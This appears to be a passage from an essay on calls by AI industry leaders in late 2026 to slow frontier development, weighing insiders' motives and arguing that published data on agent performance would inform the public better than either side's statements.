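In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the AI industry to control how fast it advances. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed, and many employees of AI companies also asked for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. By early December, Amodei had written a second part, which, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, set out five things that AI legislation should include.

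These calls show that insiders, and not only film-makers and outsiders, fear very rapid progress. The people making them have seen models and results that the public has not, and many would lose money if development slowed. But the calls don't show that human-level AI is near. Someone might want a slower pace because of the summer's hacking incidents or unemployment, without believing that a million copies could start an intelligence explosion.

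O'Sullivan's suspicion about motives also applies here. A company near the front might benefit from rules that hold back its rivals, and a warning that its product could transform the world may impress investors. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, around the time it released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone else. Companies that reject a slowdown have just as much money at stake, so their confidence is no better evidence.

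The public would learn more from further published data than from either side's statements. OpenAI now reports how often its agents succeed at real research tasks, and Google has released a similar chart. Naam wants Anthropic to do the same, arguing that a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress has a duty to let others check.
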